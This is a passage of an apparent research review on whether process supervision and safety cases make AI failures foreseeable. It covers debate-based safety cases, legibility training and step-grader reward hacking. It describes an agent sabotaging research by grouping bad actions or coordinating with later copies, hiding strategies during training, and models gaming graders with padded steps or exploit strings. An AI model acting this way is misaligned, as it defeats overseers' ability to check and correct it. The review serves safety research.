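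He makes this precise with two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that any single decision could matter if the system behaved well afterwards. The second, k, is the delay before the system can learn from a decision, measured in decisions. Over T decisions, the system should do worse than an aligned one by no more than a constant times

ρ × k × √T.

Because of the square root, 100 times as many decisions allow only ten times the total loss, so the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The product ρk is roughly the damage the system can do before retraining corrects it, and it has to be small compared with everything at stake. If the invoice company limits each payment to £1,000 and retrains after every 500 invoices, ρk is £500,000, which a large manufacturer could probably absorb but a corner shop couldn't.

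In this setting, a developer doesn't need to predict where failures will occur. When an unfamiliar kind of invoice arrives, the system may handle it badly for a while, but people notice and retrain it. The mathematical guarantee doesn't strictly cover neural networks, although Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

His argument assumes that developers have a good objective to train on, so they must be able to tell when a decision was bad. He warns that if people couldn't understand what AI was doing, its small decisions could still add up to a great deal of trouble. For example, a system that overpaid every supplier by 10p might never make a payment that looked wrong. A low average failure rate is therefore enough only when decisions are small and reversible and people can tell whether they were right.

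Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, try to build a safety case for such a setting. They consider a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developers train the agent through debates, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a human, or a model that simulates one, judges the result. While the agent is in use, further debates assess each of its actions, for example whether it is the right next step. This resembles process supervision in which AI helps the overseer.

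The agent works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They use the paper only if it passes several further debates.

The safety case rests on four main claims. Training has taught the agent to debate well, and an agent that debates well is mostly correct. The agent's error rate won't rise above some level ε while it is in use, because training continues. Finally, an agent with that error rate can't cause unacceptable harm.

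Buhl and colleagues have no good way to tell where the judging fails, so instead of predicting which actions will be wrong, they assume that every error does as much harm as it could. They argue that sabotage would require at least Z bad actions, and that the agent can't take that many in a single run. Their argument combines a claim about how often errors occur with a bound on what a few errors can do.

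Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, an average of two per run. If sabotage takes ten bad actions and they occur independently, about one run in 20,000 will contain enough. But the average would be the same if every fifth run contained ten bad actions and the others none, and an agent trying to sabotage the research would have a reason to group them this way. The developers therefore need a limit on the number of bad actions in each run, as well as a low average. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that bad actions could also build up across runs if the agent interfered with the reset or coordinated with later copies of itself.

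In a high-stakes setting, where a few bad actions can do unacceptable harm, the last two of the four claims fail because retraining may come too late and even a low error rate allows one disastrous action. Buhl and colleagues hope that debates could check possible actions before the agent takes them. They also find it plausible, but offer no evidence, that human judges make fewer mistakes about the most serious errors. This is a form of the predictability claim because it concerns which failures remain.

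They don't think current techniques can support a strong version of even the low-stakes argument. Developers would need evidence, for instance, that the agent didn't avoid certain strategies during training to keep them from being reinforced, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence.

### What a case for process supervision has to show

The claim that a developer needs to support depends on what the safety case asks people to rely on.

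| Part of the safety case | Claim it needs | What the invoice company would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some work unchecked | Frequency, for that work | How often A fails on invoices in pounds |
| Sending the rest to reviewers | Anticipation | That forecasts made before the tests identified the failures, and that clerks catch enough of them |
| Correcting mistakes afterwards | Monitoring | How quickly it notices wrong payments and how often it recovers the money |
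| Ruling out a disaster | Bounding | That A can't exceed or change the payment limit |

If decisions are small, reversible and easy to judge, a safety argument depends mostly on the frequency claim. Predictable failures would make review easier, but if outcome supervision resulted in fewer failures, a developer would have little reason to prefer process supervision on safety grounds. This changes when the measured score hides failures, as with the reward hacks described earlier.

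If a single failure would be unacceptable, the safety case needs a bound that holds even if forecasts of where failures occur are wrong. Testing can't establish a low enough average failure rate, and even a persuasive account of where failures occur might be wrong. Monitoring can help only if people have time to act after noticing a problem and before the harm occurs. Approving actions in advance provides that time, but it stops only the actions that overseers recognise as dangerous.

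*Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises much of the work on alignment safety cases for justifying systems after development, when the established practice in other industries is to use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Anticipating failures is therefore probably most valuable before deployment. For example, a company that foresees large fraudulent payments can arrange a payment limit with its bank before it connects the software to its accounts.

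A safety case needs a limit on the number of failures, even when the developer can predict them perfectly. Suppose the invoice company expands abroad and foreign invoices grow from 15% to 30% of the total. A fails on each kind of invoice exactly as often as before, so the company's forecasts are still correct. But its clerks can check only half the foreign invoices, and the residual failure rate rises from 0.4% to about 7.9%. If they rush to check all of them and catch only 90% of the failures, the rate is about 1.8%, slightly worse than B's. The company has to decide in advance how many failures its clerks can handle, and stop giving A more work when its failures reach that number.

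## Whether people can foresee and catch the failures of understandable systems

The invoice company gains from system A only if it knows which invoices A gets wrong and its clerks catch more than about 82% of the errors they see. Researchers have usually tested these two abilities separately. Some experiments asked people to predict where a system would succeed or fail, and others asked them to spot mistakes in work they were reviewing.

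### Guessing from a few answers

People often decide what to use a language model for after watching it answer a few questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) examines how people generalise from these answers and how this affects the model's performance in use.

A benchmark scores a model by adding up

p(x) × t(x)

over all questions x, where p(x) is the question's share of the test and t(x) is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it doesn't. In use, people choose the questions. Vafa and colleagues therefore replace p(x) with a share that depends on what people believe about the model. A more capable model can then get a lower score, because people give it questions it can't answer.

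In their example, two models answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else. The second can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the first is good only for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all maths. Suppose the user has 100 questions of each kind. The user gives the first model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the second model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly, or 67%. The second model gives 100 more right answers but also 100 wrong ones, so the user would have been better off with the weaker model if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good.

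Vafa and colleagues prove that if one model correctly answers every question a weaker model does, and neither is always right or always wrong, some way of choosing questions will still make the weaker model do better in use. Whether people actually choose questions that way has to be tested empirically.

The researchers collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 benchmark tasks, ranging from law exams to puzzles designed to be hard for language models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change it. BERT, a small language model that the researchers trained on these judgements, usually predicted which pairs would lead people to change their estimates. It predicted a change more often after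 a wrong answer than after a right one.

These habits would work reasonably well for judging a person, but language models have unusual gaps in their abilities. Llama-2 70B, for instance, correctly worked out which positions footballers held after a series of swaps, then failed on a nearly identical problem. People who had seen the first answer became more confident that it would solve the second.

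Vafa and colleagues then used BERT's estimates of people's beliefs to score eight language models. If b is the estimated belief that a model will get a question right, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, the score for that question is

y × b + α × (1 − y) × (1 − b).

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a higher α gives more weight to wrong answers. With α at 1, which suits someone willing to use a model that is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. With α at 99, which suits someone who wants to be 99% sure the model is right, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and Alpaca, one of the smallest models, scored highest, at 0.392.

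Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence where mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because at the strictest setting all eight scores lie within 0.013 of each other. That setting counts almost only the questions a model got wrong, and the scores imply that people would have given every model a slightly better than 60% chance of getting those right. When people are mostly optimistic, a model scores higher just by being right more often, so GPT-4's lead at the lenient setting doesn't show that people understood it better. The results are stronger evidence that people can't foresee the failures of any of these models from one answer than that larger models' failures are harder to foresee.

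The scores also average people's estimated confidence, and nobody in the study decided whether to use a particular model. Someone who insisted on being 99% sure would probably have rarely used any of the eight models. All eight are now several generations old, and Vafa and colleagues expect people's guesses to change as they learn more about what language models can do.

Participants knew nothing about how the models worked. The study therefore shows how badly people forecast from very little evidence, but not whether understanding a model's method would help them.

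### Errors that follow a simple rule

People can learn some patterns of failure more easily than others. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) ran experiments on an AI system's "error boundary", which separates the cases it gets right from those it gets wrong. People learned more accurately when to trust the system if the boundary was simple, the system erred consistently within it, and the cases had few features. The human and AI together then also got better results.

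For example, pharmacists would quickly learn that a program misses every error in prescriptions for children under five. It would take them much longer to learn that it misses about half the errors in evening doses of liquid medicine for children under five who also take an antibiotic. Even then, they couldn't tell which of those prescriptions the program had got wrong.

This is good evidence that predictable failures help oversight, but it offers little evidence about endorsed methods. Failures can follow a simple pattern in an opaque system and a complicated one in a system built entirely from approved steps. *Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting* reports that players who won more often with an AI partner had better estimates of its abilities, and proposes that people need to study an AI's behaviour as well as the technology behind it. Better estimates may have helped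 those players win, or playing well may have taught them more about their partner. Researchers still know fairly little about which error patterns are easiest to handle, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier work compares them.

People won't learn the pattern of rare failures from experience, so any forecast of something like the £5 million fraud has to come from understanding how the system works.

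### When the most accurate model is not the best partner

A follow-up paper, *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020), examines when a less accurate program would make a better partner. It considers a person who either accepts a program's answer or does the task alone, depending on how confident the program is.

Suppose a pharmacist earns one point for every prescription that ends up correct and loses one for every mistake. She can work out a prescription herself, always correctly, but loses half a point for the effort. Program C is right about 90 prescriptions in 100 but has high confidence in only 40 of its answers, all of them correct. She accepts those and works out the other 60, scoring 40 + 30 = 70. Program D is right about only 80 but has high confidence in 70, again all correct, so with D she scores 70 + 15 = 85. D's extra errors don't lower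 her score because they are all on prescriptions she works out herself.

In general, let c be the chance that the program's answer is right and a the chance that the person would be right. Let β be the penalty for a mistake and λ the cost of doing the task. Accepting the answer is worth c − β(1 − c) on average, and doing the task is worth a − β(1 − a) − λ. The person should therefore accept when

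c ≥ a − λ / (1 + β).

The pharmacist's threshold for accepting an answer is 0.75. If a mistake lost five points instead of one, the threshold would be about 0.92, and she would accept fewer answers.

The researchers trained one set of models for accuracy and another for the team's expected score. On an artificial dataset designed to show the effect, the second approach lowered a simple model's accuracy from about 86% to 69% while raising the team's average score from 0.593 to 0.654. But the score the team actually earned fell on all four real datasets, which concerned credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital.

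The expected score, which depends on how much probability the model gives to the correct answer, rose on most of the real datasets. On the hospital data, it rose from 0.694 to 0.760, but the team's actual score fell from 0.800 to 0.765. The mismatch persisted when the researchers searched exhaustively for the best model on simplified versions of the data, so poor training wasn't the only cause. On one of the credit datasets, the new model learned to give uncertain predictions for every case. The team then scored 0.5, the same as a person working alone, down from 0.575 with the more accurate model.

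The argument that a less accurate model can be a better partner is sound, and it is the same argument that favoured system A. The experiments are much weaker evidence that developers can train such a partner. They involved no real people, only a simulated person who always made the best choice and took the model's stated confidence at face value. The expected gains also shrank on most datasets as the penalty for mistakes rose, because the simulated person accepted fewer answers and so had less use for the model.

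### Seeing how a model works

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) provides the strongest evidence against the idea that understanding a system helps people catch its mistakes. In four randomised experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a pricing model. The model was a simple formula that added a fixed amount for each bathroom, each square foot and so on, using either two features of an apartment or all eight. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only the price it produced.

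In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference between the groups came from how the researchers presented the model, not from its accuracy.

In the first experiment, participants practised on ten apartments. For each of the next 12, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms.

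Participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where people made larger errors than the model did. On the apartment with three bathrooms, participants who saw a formula corrected the model's price less than those who didn't. The second experiment used lower prices, closer to those in the rest of the United States, and had the same result.

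Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. The first is information overload, in which people busy reading a formula may not notice that an apartment has more bathrooms than bedrooms. The second is anchoring, in which a number people have in mind pulls their next estimate towards it. Someone who can work out the model's price starts from a figure that is too high. People who couldn't see the formula often assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they underestimated the model's price, which happened to put them closer to a sensible one.

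The other two experiments support this account. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. Seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the unusual prices. In the fourth, participants didn't have to guess the model's prediction, which removed one source of anchoring, but those who saw the formula still corrected the prediction less. When a warning in red pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, this difference essentially disappeared.

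In a pilot for the third experiment, participants estimated each apartment's price before seeing the model's prediction. Those who had seen the two-feature formula on earlier apartments gave estimates closer to the model's. They may have learned to price apartments the way the model did, which would make them less useful as a check on it.

These results are consistent with the finding about simple error boundaries. *Beyond Accuracy* varied the pattern of the AI's errors, while Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues kept the errors the same and varied what people could see of the model. People may benefit from failures that follow a simple rule even if they don't benefit from seeing how the system works.

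The apartment experiments are limited evidence about professional reviewers. The participants were members of the public doing a short online task for a flat fee of $1 to $2.50, so they earned no more for careful work. The experiments also used only one kind of model in one setting, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say results might differ with experts or other tasks.

The researchers had foreseen the model's failure because they could see from its formula that it would overvalue bathrooms, and they used this to choose the unusual apartments. They point out that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Studying the formula in advance therefore helped them predict a mistake, although seeing it while estimating prices made people less likely to correct that mistake.

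Even predicting a model's output becomes difficult as the model grows. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the eight-feature formula were worse at guessing the model's predictions than those who saw no formula. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work through models that researchers usually consider interpretable. As the number of operations rose, participants became less accurate both at working out a prediction and at judging how a small change to the input would affect it.

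### Training solutions to be checkable

A person checking a language model's work usually sees a written solution to one problem, not a general formula. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) studied how training affects whether people can check such solutions. They used models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems.

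A model was first trained only on whether its final answers were correct. It became much more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became almost unreadable. People given 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as training went on. They struggled most on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, which is where a reviewer would be most useful.

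Kirchner and colleagues then tried a training game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. A larger one, the prover, writes the solutions. It is rewarded for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions from all the rounds so far, including the incorrect ones that earlier verifiers accepted.

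The game is designed so that the verifier accepts the helpful prover's solutions and rejects every wrong solution that a similar model could produce. To meet both conditions, the helpful prover has to write correct solutions that can be told apart from convincing wrong ones.

The results depended on the verifier's size. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that, training became unstable and the solutions were poor. With one as large as the prover, the verifier didn't become harder to fool, and the solutions were again hard to read. The researchers can't rule out that other training settings would have fixed both problems.

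Kirchner and colleagues tested whether legibility to the verifier carried over to people by having 75 people judge solutions from the helpful prover, half of them correct. They collected nearly 16,000 judgements. People became faster and more accurate over the rounds of model training, and by the end they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those the model had written before this training. The prover was also considerably more accurate than at the start.

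The model trained for legibility was less accurate than the model trained only on answers, a difference called the legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% and 80%. Kirchner and colleagues think their comparison may exaggerate the tax, partly because they could have stopped training the answer-only model earlier, when it was less accurate but easier to read.

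If those figures are right, the legible model fails on 40 problems in 100 and the other model on 20. If reviewers catch half of the other model's errors, ten get through. For fewer than ten of the legible model's errors to get through, reviewers would have to catch more than 30 of the 40, or more than 75%. Kirchner and colleagues report how often people judged correctly overall, which doesn't separate the errors they missed from the correct solutions they rejected. Their results therefore show that legibility makes checking easier, but not that it makes up for the additional errors.

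Most of the human evidence also concerns honest mistakes, because the solutions came from a prover trained to give correct solutions. The sneaky prover's errors became harder to spot during training. In one early solution, it adds 45 and 90 to get 110, then makes several other obvious mistakes. In a later one, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon covers 400. The otherwise sensible solution divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875, so the flatmates buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75.

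In a pilot study with only ten participants, people did fairly well at judging sneaky solutions but got worse over the rounds. They saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected the result, and Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot "potentially flawed". If the decline is real, training a model to write checkable work also produces a model that is better at writing wrong solutions that look sound.

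The method also rewards final answers without anyone approving the steps. Kirchner and colleagues say they impose no structure on the reasoning. They distinguish legibility, which lets a reader verify a solution, from explainability, which lets the reader see how the model reached it. A legible solution may therefore come from a method that nobody endorsed.

### Explaining the answer afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested avoiding the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and another turn its rough work into something readable. Kim and Lee tried this by training a solver only for correctness, then training a "translator" to rewrite its solutions so that a smaller verifier could check them.

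On 1,024 test problems, the solver answered 57.0% correctly, and the solver and translator together answered 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached 22.3%. Using a separate translator may explain only part of this gap. The prover in their version of the original game wrote its checkable solution without reasoning first, which Kim and Lee say could be another main cause of its low accuracy. They also used much smaller models than Kirchner and colleagues did.

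The experiment included no human evaluation, so it shows that the translator preserved accuracy but not that people could check its work. The paper does report that the translator's explanations generally became shorter and more structured. In one example, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. The solver calculates 126 for today, then adds 42 to get 168. After eight rounds of training, the translator also calculates 126 for today, but then states the answer as 168 without showing the addition.

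Kim and Lee say this explanation "gets straight to the point", but it leaves out the one step that produces the answer. The sneaky translator's explanation of the same problem has almost the same steps and ends with 126. A reader who didn't know how to solve the problem would probably find the wrong explanation more convincing, because its answer at least follows from its last step.

One example doesn't show how often this happens, but nothing in the training prevents it. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it has the same final answer as the solver's solution, and 99.8% of their translations did. The translator is also instructed to use the same reasoning as the solver, but the reward doesn't measure whether it does. If the solver reached its answer by a shortcut, the translator could write a respectable argument for the same answer and get the full reward.

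The translator also has some incentive to make wrong answers convincing. In Kim and Lee's theory, it earns more for a more convincing explanation whether or not the solver was right. Under the different reward they used in practice, when the solver is wrong, an explanation loses points for being more convincing than average but loses even more for being less convincing.

Whether this matters depends on why someone is reading the explanation. A valid argument establishes the answer to a maths problem regardless of how the solver found it. But a reviewer who wants to predict what the system will do next needs to know whether it used a shortcut. The explanation would also do little to address Byrnes's concern about what an AI is planning.

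Separating the two tasks may have one safety advantage. Kirchner and colleagues worry that training a model's working to look good could encourage it to hide its intentions. If developers train only the translator for readability, they leave the solver's working alone, and reviewers can still check it when an explanation seems wrong. But this working may be as hard to read as the solutions from the model Kirchner and colleagues trained only on answers.

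### Foreseeing failures and catching them

None of these studies tests the whole process that a safety case would rely on, in which people use their knowledge of a method to forecast its failures and reviewers then catch them.

| Study | What people saw | What they had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | One answer from an unnamed model | Guess whether it would get another question right |
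| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | A model's predictions, with or without its formula | Guess its predictions, then estimate the true price |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A written solution | Decide within 45 seconds whether it was correct |

Modest evidence suggests that understanding a system helps people foresee its failures when the system is simple or they have time to study it. People could predict the output of a two-feature formula, and researchers who examined it could say which apartments it would misprice. But people can predict a system's output without seeing that it will be wrong. Participants who correctly guessed that the model would add $350,000 for a third bathroom still had to realise that the bathroom wasn't worth that much. Legible solutions may help even less, since each explains a single answer and need not show how the model would handle a different problem.

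The evidence on whether people can catch failures is mixed. Legible solutions helped people judge maths answers, but a visible formula made people worse at correcting prices. One likely reason is that the mistakes differed in kind. A wrong maths solution usually contains a step that a careful reader can fault, such as the division in the painting problem. The pricing formula worked as designed and its arithmetic was correct, but it failed because it ignored the number of bedrooms. People reading a list of what a method considers may not notice what it leaves out.

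This difference could be a problem for process supervision. If overseers reject every step they can see is wrong, more of the remaining failures should resemble the mispriced apartment or the iron-supplement procedure, which discarded the studies that would have revealed the harm. Rereading the steps would be a poor way to catch these failures. Reviewers might be good at catching errors in a model's ordinary work but much worse at catching those that remain after developers train it on approved steps.

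The apartment experiments suggest that people's understanding of a method is better used before deployment, when someone can work out which cases the method handles badly and have the software flag them for reviewers, as the researchers' red warning did. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also suggest that a separate program could detect unusual cases, which wouldn't require anyone to understand the main system. They add that reviewers could make their own estimates before seeing the system's. At the invoice company, a clerk who has already worked out the right payment is less likely to accept a wrong one, but the software then saves the clerk little time.

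## Whether failures stay predictable under training pressure and growing capability

A forecast of where a system fails can go out of date when developers train the system further or replace it with a more capable one, because the forecast is based on the version people studied. After an update, the invoice company might find that system A's mistakes had spread from foreign invoices to refunds, or that A had learned to make wrong payments look right.

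### Accuracy has grown faster than reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two benchmarks to test 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, such as issuing a refund or changing a booking, and they used only the 26 airline tasks that others had checked for errors.

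They measured accuracy separately from four other properties. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with faults and reworded instructions. Predictability, as they use the word, is whether the agent's confidence matches its results. Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm that does. They averaged the first three into a reliability score but left out safety, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. Over the two years, accuracy rose substantially, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

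To measure consistency, the researchers ran each task five times. If p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, the task scores

(2p − 1)²,

and outcome consistency is the average of this over all tasks. A task that the agent always completes scores 1, and so does a task that it never completes. Four successes in five score 0.36, and three in five score only 0.04. All 15 models had fairly low consistency, although the researchers turned off deliberate randomness wherever the settings allowed it. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, possibly because larger models know more ways to approach a task.

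Inconsistency limits how precisely anyone can anticipate failures. If an agent handles the same refund correctly on three runs out of five, even someone who knows everything about the task can't predict whether the next run will succeed. They can still learn that refunds are risky and check all of them. Rewording is harder to plan for. Most of the agents handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when given a rephrased instruction with the same meaning. A forecast based on one wording might fail for customers who use another.

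The predictability score is based on the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts. If c is the agent's confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 when it succeeds and 0 when it fails, the score is

1 − the average of (c − y)².

An agent that reports 90% confidence loses 0.01 on a task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The score combines calibration with discrimination, which is whether the agent is more confident about tasks it completes than about tasks it fails. Someone deciding which results to check needs discrimination. An agent that completes 80% of its tasks and always reports 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.84, but its reports don't help identify the failures. If it completed 95% and always reported 95%, it would score about 0.95, and its reports still wouldn't help. A rising score may therefore reflect little more than rising accuracy.

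Rabanser and colleagues also report calibration and discrimination separately. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. Predictability was higher on the checked τ-bench tasks than on the full set, partly because a faulty answer key makes an agent that is confident and right look overconfident.

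All of these figures describe the system's stated confidence. Nobody in the study forecast where an agent would fail. The researchers asked each agent how confident it was after it had finished the task, so a manager couldn't use the answer to decide whether to assign the task to that agent.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by acting erratically. They ran models on the same question many times and split the error into two parts:

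error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance. For example, three programs might each process a £100 invoice many times.

| Payments on repeated runs | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
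| £90 or £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| £100 or £120, equally often | 100 | 100 | 200 | 0.5 |

The researchers used versions of this split suited to multiple-choice questions and to automatically tested coding tasks. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The models included Anthropic's Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes.

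Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because hard questions need more reasoning, the researchers controlled for difficulty by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably more incoherent. Instructing models to reason for longer, however, slightly lowered error-incoherence for all but one model.

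Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though this trend was noisy.

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes less erratic. If a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, its error-incoherence is 20%. If a larger model has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 1, its error-incoherence is 50%, although its variance is half the small model's.

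Consistent errors also aren't necessarily foreseeable. A program might misread the same 40 invoices every time, though nothing distinguishes them from the rest. Its error-incoherence would be zero, but nobody could predict which new invoices it would misread. Another program might miss half the dosing errors in children's prescriptions, and different ones each time. Its errors would be partly incoherent, but pharmacists would know to check children's prescriptions. Error-incoherence is measured over repeated attempts at one task, whereas an overseer mostly needs to know how failures are spread across different tasks.

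Consistent errors are nevertheless easier to learn about, because anyone who tests the right case once will see the mistake and can expect it again, whereas an inconsistent error may not appear in the test. The remedies also differ. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers would reduce the expected squared error of the program that pays £90 or £110 from 100 to 10, but the error of the program that always pays £110 would stay at 100. But a company can't average payments it has already sent, and Hägele and colleagues point out that agents often can't undo their actions.

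A consistent error may do more damage than a random one if nobody finds it. Over 1,000 invoices, the program that always pays £110 overpays by £10,000, while the one that pays £90 or £110 will typically end up about £300 out in either direction. Checking against a second copy of the first program wouldn't reveal the overpayments, because the copy would make them too. If the consistent error is pursuing a wrong goal, each bad action can also prepare for the next. The debate-based safety case described earlier depends on bad actions not accumulating in this way.

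Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a goal nobody intended. However, their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe the models' training objectives were not meaningfully wrong for those tasks. They worry that where developers reward the wrong thing, the resulting bias could become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. Reward hacking happens when developers reward the wrong thing, so the finding is least reassuring for the problem that process supervision is most supposed to help with.

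Neither study compares models trained on approved steps with similar models trained on outcomes. Hägele and colleagues note that variance usually accumulates over a long task unless something corrects it. An overseer who approves each step might provide that correction, but one with a blind spot might also turn scattered mistakes into consistent ones. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model both ways and compare how the errors are distributed.

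### Learning to please the grader

Lightman and colleagues used their step-trained grader to choose among finished solutions. Training a model to earn high scores from such a grader puts the grader under much more pressure. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in two attempts out of 100. The grader approves both, along with three wrong attempts that begin with a long, tidy restatement of the problem. Training reinforces all five. Restating a problem is easier to learn than solving it, so the next batch contains more restatements. The grader approves many of those too, so the scores rise even though the model gets no better at maths.

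Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) observed something close to this in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a small model on problems from AIME, a difficult American school maths competition, with a step-grader's scores as the only reward. The model's scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, but it got fewer than 4% of the answers right. They attribute 43% of the increase in reward to style. A model this small would have struggled with AIME anyway, so its low accuracy is less surprising than the grader's high scores.

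The two step-graders in the study encouraged opposite behaviour. With Skywork, the model wrote elaborate but flawed reasoning, while with the other, from the Qwen family, it avoided errors by writing very little, almost none of it substantive. A developer who knew only that training had used a step-grader couldn't have predicted which would happen.

Simpler tests gave little warning. Rewording a solution barely changed either grader's score. The researchers then searched for strings that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 word fragments raised the average score given by the smallest Skywork grader from 0.24 to 0.95. The same kind of search lowered the Qwen grader's scores, which would have made it look safe, but the model trained against it learned to exploit it.

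Some exploits are easy to understand afterwards. If a grader averages its marks over all the steps, a solution with three good steps and one bad one scores 0.75. Adding 16 trivial but correct steps raises the score to 0.95 without fixing the mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models did inflate the number of steps when training averaged step scores. In another setup, the model attempted the given problem, then attached a different problem with a finished solution, and the grader gave it full marks.

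The graders in these experiments are models, and people might be harder to fool. But people can't read every step of a long training run, so developers use models in their place. One experiment did reward agreement with human judgement fairly directly. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to write critiques and rewarded it when they resembled critiques written by people. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its process reward rose unreasonably while its outcome reward declined. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition.

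This kind of exploitation can undermine both claims for endorsed methods. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on step scores combined into a single reward. It solved 31% of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 71% for the same model trained on answers. With seven billion parameters, both kinds of training reached about 92%, so the damage isn't inevitable. The damage also depended on how training used the scores. A version that gave each step its own credit, still without checking answers, reached 68% with the smaller model.

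The remaining failures are also hard to catch, because training has selected them for looking right to the grader. A reviewer who looks for the same signs of good work will tend to approve them too, though a different grader may not. On a set of hard problems, solutions from the exploited model scored 0.51 with the grader used in training and 0.03 with another. *EST-PRM* (2026) suggests why a second grader can help. It made superficial changes to 4,687 pieces of mathematical reasoning without affecting their correctness. Of the five step-graders it tested, two were most sensitive to changes of position and two others to added steps. A developer could therefore keep one grader out of training and use it as a monitor. That grader stops being an independent check if training ever rewards the model for scoring well with it.

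Several researchers recommend giving checks of the final answer priority over other rewards. VeriGate uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem has failed, since checking the answers then can't show which attempt was better. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent whose reward for good behaviour kept rising while its accuracy fell, and recommends giving that reward only when the answer is correct. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes outcome rewards as the hardest to exploit because they rely on checking against the truth.

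That holds only if the check captures what people want. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that answer science questions by guessing and then testing the guess, instead of deriving the answer. The paper conjectures that rewarding only the final answer encourages this, and suggests penalising the process as well. Where both the answer and the process can be checked, each check can make up for some of the other's weaknesses. But the tasks for which Uesato and colleagues recommend process feedback have no reliable answer check, so a developer who sees the reward rise can't tell whether the work is improving.

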